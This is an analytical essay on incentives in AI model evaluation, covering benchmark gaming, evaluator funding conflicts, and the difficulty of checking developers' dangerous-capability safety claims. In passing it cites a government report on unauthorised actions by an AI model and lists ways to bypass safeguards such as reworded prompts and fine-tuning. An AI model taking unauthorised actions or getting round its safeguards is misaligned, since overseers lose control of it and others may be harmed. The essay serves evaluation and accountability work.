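OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Ganhotra reports that the top score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of those tasks were broken. Part of the rise was real, because models had become much better at programming, but buyers couldn't tell how much without a clean set of tasks to compare with.

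### How the test setup can change a ranking

Even if no model has seen the answers, the test setup can move scores by more than the gap between rival models. In programming tests, the model runs inside other software that supplies its tools and controls what it remembers and when it stops. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, mentions a team that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on such tasks by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

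In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models. Marie compared their announced scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Meta's lead over OpenAI is about one and a half tasks out of 113. Meta gave no margin of error, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), but the public DeepSWE leaderboard does. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard uses the same software, mini-SWE-agent, for every model and runs the full set of tasks four times.

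Meta followed part of this procedure. It ran Muse Spark 1.3 itself with mini-SWE-agent and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. The leaderboard did not yet list the new model on 4 September. This makes the comparison fairer than many, but the time limits or the treatment of crashed runs could still have differed between Meta's runs and the leaderboard's.

Two of Meta's comparisons that include Muse Spark 1.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5 suggest how much the software matters. In the earlier one, which Agentpedia reproduces, each model used its developer's software. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, the two models' scores come from the public leaderboard, where both used mini-SWE-agent.

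| Model | Own developer's software | Shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Gap | 5.7 points | 19.0 points |

Other settings, such as how long each model could think, may have changed too. Whatever the cause, the gap between two unchanged models more than tripled. The new model, Muse Spark 1.3, led Opus 5's newer score by 1.4 points, but would have appeared to lead by about 10 points if compared with the older score.

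Mixing scores from different tables can reverse a ranking. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks, Meta's table lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 49.6%, just behind Opus 5 at 50.3%. Marie notes that Anthropic's table lists Opus 5 at only 26.9% on a benchmark of the same name. A reader who compared each developer's score for its own model would conclude that Meta's model was almost twice as good.

Buyers also need to know whether they can use the setup that produced a score. Meta's best results came from a "max" setting that it was holding back for more safety tests. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored the available version at 61 on its general index and Fable 5.1 at 66, the reverse of their order on DeepSWE. The index covers many abilities besides programming, so the two results don't contradict each other, but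 a buyer who saw only one of them could be misled.

A developer can also try many setups and publish the best score, and the arithmetic of the 27 versions applies here too. Marie worries that a new model gets this tuning while its rivals are shown with older or less favourable scores. But developers don't always tilt the comparison their way. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes using either a rival's published score or Meta's own measurement, whichever favoured the rival. Version 1.3 scored eight points higher than Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, but TechRepublic reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, called it "competitive" with Fable 5.1 at software development and "better than" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

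### A search for gaming across many benchmarks

These cases might be unusual. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for gaming across benchmarks in general and found no statistically significant sign of it. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five researchers, but the team published its code, so others can check the analysis.

They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from the scores. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

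To look for gaming, the researchers separated benchmarks that at least one of eight leading developers had ever reported from those that none had. If developers train for the tests they report, or report only those on which their models score well, models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks. The researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with ten unreported ones.

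Models did look more capable on the reported benchmarks, by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress. To see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, the researchers divided the benchmarks into two groups at random many times, then repeated the test with different benchmarks as the fixed point of the scale. Random splits produced a difference that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on the fixed point. The average was 22%, well above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

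This is evidence against the idea that AI scores are mostly the result of gaming, because models would then do much worse on tests that no leading developer advertises. The method also predicted scores quite well from a single number for each model, which suggests that most benchmarks, reported or not, largely measure the same thing.

The test could still have missed a fairly large effect. If chance produces a difference of 0.12 about 22% of the time, random differences between the groups have a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16, depending on whether the 22% counts differences in both directions. The measured difference would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 to be statistically significant. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting gaming, the true effect would have needed to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten best models in the study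 were within about 0.2 units of one another, so gaming could have changed their order without the test detecting it.

Some kinds of gaming would be hard to detect no matter how large they were. If every developer's training raised its models' capability by the same amount on all reported benchmarks, the method would treat those benchmarks as easier, because it estimates their difficulty from the same scores. The models would then look no more capable on them. If some developers gained more than others, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, averaging over all models would hide much of the difference.

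The choice of data also makes gaming harder to find. The researchers left out entries that used software built for one benchmark, since these could distort their estimates. That was sensible for measuring progress, but it removed some of the most likely cases of gaming. They also counted a benchmark as reported if a single developer mentioned it once, even if no other developer ever trained for it.

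The same study did find differences between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while several of Anthropic's models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the two companies concentrate on different skills. The pattern could also be partly gaming, at least for SWE-bench Verified, which developers reported widely. Testing the models on programming tasks that no developer had seen would help separate the two explanations, because a model that is really better at programming should keep its advantage.

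## Who pays the evaluator

A developer that can choose among scores can often choose among evaluators too, and the evaluators know it. Under developer-pays, the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Bond markets have worked in much the same way since the 1970s, and much of the theory and evidence on this arrangement comes from them. The company that sells a bond, called the issuer, pays a credit rating agency to judge the risk that buyers won't be repaid.

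### Kind ratings from honest raters

In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp modelled rating agencies that never lie. Each agency makes an unbiased forecast of a product's value, as likely to be too low as too high. The issuer collects several forecasts and publishes the highest, so buyers who don't allow for this selection pay too much. With two agencies, the published rating is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average.

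Issuers had been paying for ratings for decades, but ratings became too generous only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the change to products becoming more complex. Agencies roughly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little from a second opinion. Suppose an extra rating costs $1 and buyers pay $1 more for each extra point. If the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, a second rating brings in only $0.56 on average, so the issuer doesn't buy one. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the second rating brings in $2.82. The issuer then buys both and publishes the higher one, which biases published ratings even though the agencies are as honest as before.

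AI models are complex products too, and careful evaluators often rank them differently. Even when evaluators publish everything, a developer can choose which findings to advertise. If it commissions private evaluations, it can also withhold the worst results.

### When a rater gains by inflating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that agencies are honest. In its model, as in much of the real market, the issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if the rating is published. An agency therefore usually earns nothing from proposing a bad rating. When it proposes a good rating for a bad product, it gets its fee but risks its reputation if the product fails.

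Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Good products never default, and bad ones default 20% of the time. The agency's analysis is right 90% of the time, and a default on a product it rated "good" costs it 100 in lost business. If the analysis rates a product "bad" and the agency publishes "good" anyway, the chance of a default is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The agency therefore expects to lose 18 in business, and it inflates the rating if the fee is higher than that.

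The fee an agency can charge for an inflated rating depends on how many buyers trust it. Suppose a "good" rating would be worth 50 to the issuer if every buyer took it at face value, but sophisticated buyers ignore ratings they know are inflated. If a share m of buyers are trusting, the agency can charge 50m. Inflating is profitable when this fee exceeds the expected damage from inflating. If that damage is 18, m must be above 36%. In a boom, when bad products default only 5% of the time, the expected damage falls to 4.5, and inflating is profitable once more than 9% of buyers are trusting.

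Bolton and colleagues also found that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that bring it a lot of business. More accurate analysis can increase or reduce rating inflation, because it makes a good rating more valuable but also makes an inflated one more likely to end in a visible failure.

AI evaluators may have less to fear from being wrong than bond raters do, because a bond default is public and has a date, while a rare failure by an AI model may never come to light.

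### Why a second rater can make things worse

Competition between evaluators doesn't necessarily help buyers. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to full disclosure, but in his model certifiers commit in advance to what they will reveal, and buyers aren't naive. Bolton and colleagues found that two rating agencies can serve buyers worse than one, because the second gives the issuer another chance of a good rating.

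Suppose both agencies rating the same product are honest, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the product is bad, a single agency will rate it "good" 10% of the time, but at least one of the two will do so 19% of the time.

| What buyers see | Chance that the product is bad |
|---|---|
| "Good" from the only agency | 10% |
| "Good" from one of two agencies, with the other result hidden | 16% |
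| "Good" from both agencies | 1% |

If both ratings were published, a second rating agency would make buyers much better informed. But when the issuer chooses which rating to publish, buyers who take it at face value are worse off than if there were only one agency.

In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but still lets the issuer shop for a favorable one, so they would also require disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. Even then, an issuer could request a rating only from the agency it expected to be most lenient. An agency that is paid regardless of the rating also has less reason to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that regulators oversee its methods.

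### What happened to bond ratings

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated corporate bond ratings until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2009), in *Reputation and competition*, used differences in Fitch's market share between industries and over time to see how the two older agencies responded. As Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less accurately.

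Companies becoming safer could explain the rise in ratings, but it is harder to explain the weaker link between ratings and defaults that way. However, Fitch may have grown most in industries that were unusual for some other reason. When Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) allowed for unobserved differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This weakens the case that competition inflates ratings.

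S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors to charging issuers gives more direct evidence. Moody's was already charging issuers in the early 1970s. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and about the same afterwards. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that promised high fees or were of low quality. That pattern is hard to explain if S&P had simply been too strict before.

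Before the 2008 crisis, agencies rated many securities built from bundles of mortgages and other loans. One analyst wrote in a 2007 email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Bolton and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that agencies often adjusted the output of their own risk models for these securities, usually upwards. They also cite evidence that agencies rated large issuers' products more favourably, and that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. All of this fits their model, though honest analysts can also misjudge risk during a boom.

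### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers controlled who paid the auditors, which no researcher did for the bond raters. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer.

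Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements and leave a modest profit.
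- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass.

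Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, even though the legal limits hadn't changed. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish extreme violations once it knew about them.

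The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without random assignment or repeat checks. The higher fee may have helped too, since some auditors had been charging too little to cover the measurements. AI evaluation also lacks some things that Gujarat had. The law there required the audits, a regulator could act on them, and an engineer with the right equipment could check a reading at the same chimney. An evaluator's judgement that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon can't be checked as easily.

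### Arena's customers

Arena has become the best-known test of whether an AI evaluator can take money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, began selling a service called AI Evaluations. The service offered developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on users' votes, samples of the underlying feedback so that customers could check the results, and guaranteed delivery times. By June 2026 Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million around the turn of the year.

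Annualised revenue is a recent period's income scaled up to a year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Customers pay for the evaluations they order rather than a fixed subscription, and Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the income isn't recurring, according to Constantin. Sacra, which researches private companies, infers from the speed of growth that the early revenue came mainly from a few large customers, including leading AI developers. Investors expect the growth to continue. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

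The public leaderboard remains free to read, and Arena has promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method whether or not its developer is a customer. Arena bases its claim to neutrality partly on anonymous voting and a large number of voters. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes in total and over 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months*. Arena has also published its ranking code and part of its data, and keeps a public log of changes to its method.

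LMArena also made a commercial case when its founders set up the company, arguing that staying neutral and keeping the community's trust would always be essential to its success. In terms of the bond model, LMArena has a lot of reputation to lose. If people stopped trusting the leaderboard, fewer would vote, and LMArena would have little to sell without their votes.

Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that even the appearance of commercial influence could damage trust in Arena's leaderboard, because the same developers pay for private evaluations and compete for public rank. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* raises the question of whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. Losing one large developer could cost Arena a noticeable share of its income, and Bolton and colleagues' model predicts more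 leniency towards such customers. This is a reason to watch Arena closely, but not evidence that it has ever changed a customer's score.

Some of Arena's rules address the problems in the bond market quite well. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score, so the developer can't withdraw the model because early votes look bad. This resembles the compulsory disclosure Bolton and colleagues recommend. The rule doesn't cover unreleased models, which developers can test privately and withdraw.

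Open code is only a partial safeguard. It lets outsiders check that Arena applied its formula correctly to the votes it released, but not whether the unreleased votes would give the same ranking. Arena also decides which models to show more often and which to retire, though it says its statistical method corrects for uneven sampling.

A developer that pays Arena could gain even if Arena counts every vote honestly, because testing more unreleased models gives the developer more conversation data. Data of this kind helped the small model in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

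### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A non-profit evaluator can have the same problem. In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support.

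The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after a post on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

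Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have used them to choose among versions of its model or to tune the test setup. Nothing public shows that it did. But when OpenAI announced the score in December, readers had no reason to consider the possibility, because they didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. When it added a harder set in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding and kept some of the problems from OpenAI altogether.

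In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch suggested several innocent explanations for why this score was lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders learned about the gap only because Epoch could run the test itself.

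### Paying for the questions

FrontierMath was expensive because few people can write problems that the best models can't solve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that this cost keeps rising. A question every model answers correctly can't separate the best models, so benchmarks need a constant supply of harder ones. In data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation, the hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter did.

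A good benchmark helps many people who never pay for it, so its producer has too little reason to spend money on it. If a benchmark's value grows with the square root of what its producer spends, and the producer captures half of that value, the producer will spend only a quarter of what would be best for society. A developer that wants a favourable test can make up the shortfall, and it may be the only funder available.

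Esposito and Zhang add a simple model of what the developer might want in return. A benchmark's score is a weighted total of many questions, and a developer can put effort into changing the weights. The new weight on a question is

old weight + λ × effort × a,

where λ measures how open the benchmark's designers are to influence, and a measures how much the question favours that developer's model. The developer gains more from this effort when more depends on the score and when λ is higher.

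Suppose model A scores 80% on coding and 60% on science, while model B scores 60% on coding and 80% on science. With equal weights, they tie at 70%. If A's developer persuades the test's designers to give coding a weight of 60%, A wins by 72% to 68%. Nobody has altered an answer or trained on the test, and anyone who reruns the test will get the same result.

Esposito and Zhang point out that a producer can influence an evaluation without setting explicit weights, by choosing which abilities to test, which kinds of failure to leave out, and when to retire a benchmark on which its models do badly. Their model shows which way the incentives push but not how far, and they don't measure how often developers steer a benchmark. An outsider would also struggle to tell steering from an honest opinion that coding matters more than science.

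### Other people who could pay

The simplest reform is to let developers keep paying evaluators but limit the influence that payment gives them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. The old system in Gujarat shows how badly this arrangement can fail without such limits. But Stahl and Strausz's result that buyers learn more when sellers pay still favours the arrangement, provided that something else keeps the certifier honest.

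Philanthropic funding lets an evaluator work without charging developers, but money is still short. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) considers philanthropic funding too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. FrontierMath illustrates the risk that a non-profit that can't cover the cost of a benchmark from donations may turn to a developer for funding. Evaluators funded by donations also need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

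Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. They compare this to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report attempts at interference through a protected channel.

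The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for this design, because its auditors were also paid centrally and factories didn't choose them. But factories in Gujarat couldn't opt out of audits, whereas a developer that expected bad results could refuse to join a voluntary fund or threaten to leave it. The members might also share an interest in lenient assessors, even if no single member could punish a strict one. A compulsory levy would deal with the first problem, and a board that developers don't control would help with the second.

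Koivula and Tlaie use Germany's TÜV inspection associations as their historical model. After a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The members used boilers themselves, so they had good reason to want accurate inspections. An AI developer may bear little of the cost when its model harms someone else, unless the law makes it liable.

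Insurers bear the cost of what they insure, so an inspector working for them should have no reason to be generous. Car safety offers some support for this. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which introduced a new kind of frontal crash test in 2012. Only 3 of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars did acceptably well, and the institute published all the results. Car insurers knew from many years of claims which crashes were expensive. Insurers have few AI claims to learn from, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Brundage and colleagues mention that some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer would have little reason to pay for tests of harms that its policies don't cover.

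Governments can pay for tests that nobody else would buy, and they can accept bad news about a company. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's report on the unauthorised actions of Claude Mythos 5. But this is a single case, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies or buy their models has reasons to go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. They recommend a mostly private market of auditors under a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The non-profit could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests and compare the results, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

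## Why safety claims are harder to check than capability claims

A developer wants a high score when it advertises what its model can do, but it usually wants a low one on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. A high score on those tests can bring extra safeguards and delays. Low scores are also much easier to get, because a developer can give the model too few tools or too little time, or accept a poor first result without looking for the cause. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Weak elicitation takes less work, so a developer can end up with a misleadingly low score without intending to.

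### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model always gets a low score. With strong elicitation, a dangerous model gets a high score 90% of the time, so a model that gets a low score has only a 4% chance of being dangerous. With weak elicitation, a dangerous model gets a high score only 40% of the time, and a model that gets a low score has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Weak elicitation also gives the developer a low score more often, 88% of the time instead of 73%.

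In Blackwell's terms, the weak test is a garbling of the strong one, because randomly changing some of the strong test's high scores to low ones would give the same results. If outsiders can't tell which test a developer ran and think the two are equally likely, a low score leaves a 13% chance of danger. Outsiders then give careful developers too little credit for their work and careless ones too much.

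A developer making a capability claim has a reason to correct weak elicitation, and customers may notice if the model does worse than promised. If a safety claim understates a danger, the error may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model.

### How much elicitation can add

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much models improve when testers let them work longer. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They raised the token limit, had the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right.

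| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit, in tokens | Average gain from raising the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
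| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the programming and computer tasks were small partly because the usual limits were already generous.

The researchers also used AISI's earlier results on 71 hacking exercises, where each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit, so even these scores understated what the models could do. Newer models tended to make better use of large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore most understate the abilities of the newest models, whose dangers are least known.

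McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Someone using the model would have to pick out the right answer, but this matters less for hacking, because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked.

Developers' own safety tests have shown even larger differences. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) gives several examples, which he admits are cherry-picked. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model at 0.21, while METR had scored it at 0.51. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in the company's own test, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success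 rate rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not been good enough to show that.

Google DeepMind raised a score on AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Such a large change is plausible because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The success rate over several attempts is more useful for someone who can keep trying.

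How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model, because a government can do more to improve a model than a criminal with a laptop can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they justify their elicitation by comparing it with what likely attackers could do. One developer scored 75% on this point. It had promised to match attackers' resources and listed techniques such as extra training and connecting the model to tools, but it hadn't said what resources it thought attackers had.

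### What score would count as dangerous

Suppose a developer announces that its model is safe because it scored 40% on a hacking test. Even if the testers did a good job of drawing out the model's abilities, readers need to know what score would have counted as dangerous, and whether the developer chose that threshold before seeing the result. A developer that chooses afterwards can always set the threshold above the model's score, for example at 50%. A dangerous model would then be as likely to fall "below the threshold" as a harmless one, so readers couldn't use the announcement to tell which kind the developer has.

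Stein-Perlman found that developers often gave no threshold for what score would be dangerous. OpenAI judged that its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level hacking exercises to be dangerous, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would be too high. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. For one model, it wrote that a biology test could no longer rule out danger because it was too easy. For the next generation, it reported that its models scored below the test's threshold and didn't mention the earlier warning.

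The developer must also explain why the threshold marks the point of danger. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but didn't explain how the scores led to that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison, and concluded that the model did not have dangerous biological or chemical abilities.

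These conclusions could still have been right. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high thresholds are reasonable because the tests leave out the long projects and continual learning that real work requires. A model might beat experts on a test and still be of little use in a laboratory. But a developer that believes this can say so and explain what result would change its mind. Stein-Perlman thinks this should be easy, whereas better elicitation and outside accountability would be harder.

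### Results with and without safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that block dangerous answers. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can therefore mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it refused to. Suppose a model knows the answers to 75% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 85% of the time. It will answer about 11% of them correctly, the same as a model that never refuses but knows 11% of the answers. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the first model becomes far more dangerous than the second.

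Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test their models with and without safeguards and report both sets of results. The researchers, who work at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, list several ways to bypass safeguards, including cleverly worded prompts, services that let customers train a model further, and theft of the model itself. Results without safeguards estimate how bad a bypass could be, while results with safeguards show how well the protection works against the attacks tried so far.

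The two results together affect how a developer can release a model. If the model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, the developer may be able to sell access to it but shouldn't publish its parameters, because users could then remove the safeguards. A model with no dangerous abilities may be safe to release even if it readily complies with dangerous requests, but the developer will need better safeguards before its models become more capable.

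In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on chemistry knowledge that could be misused, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

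The knowledge test alone would not have separated GPT-4o from o1, and the compliance test alone would not have separated o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used knowledge questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a formal safety assessment.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed what developers had published by early 2025, OpenAI's report on o1 was the best example they found of reporting results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models for dangerous knowledge, but hadn't said how often these still refused or how well the safeguards on the released versions worked. Google had published results only for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, even though customers could train the model further on any data they liked, which made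 the safeguards easy to remove. Meta had published one sentence about chemical and biological weapons, without saying which version it had tested. Outside evaluators couldn't supply the missing results, because they mostly had access only to versions with safeguards.

### What had improved by late 2026

Developers usually publish a report called a system card when they release a model. Anthropic's recent cards answer many of these criticisms. Anthropic now sells the same model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. In the September 2026 card for version 5.1 of both models, Anthropic states which one it used in each test. For some tests, it used a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse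 harmful requests.

The card also gives the score that Anthropic would consider notable on each biology test. Four of these results concern known biological weapons.

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen, first task | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen, second task | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (experts' average) | 0.58 |
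| Evading checks on DNA orders | all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to give significant help with known weapons and applied the safeguards it requires for that level of risk. It also warned that the DNA test may poorly predict whether the designs would work.

Anthropic's conclusion about new kinds of weapon is harder to check. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three quarters of 57 skilled human participants at designing RNA sequences. It also did better than a specialised AI model at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic calls these abilities necessary but not sufficient for designing new weapons, so even perfect scores on these tests wouldn't have put the model over the threshold.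 Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold mainly because experts found that it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

Those experts mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, which occasionally refused or did worse than it could have. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model but suspects they were somewhat more pronounced in the earlier version. It kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence. So part of the evidence for safety comes from a version that may have been less capable than the released one. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, because outsiders could hardly have discovered it.

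In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the next version also stayed below the threshold for new weapons, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. The experts' ratings don't answer that question. In an exercise with version 5.2, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed their task in the 16 hours allowed without the model.

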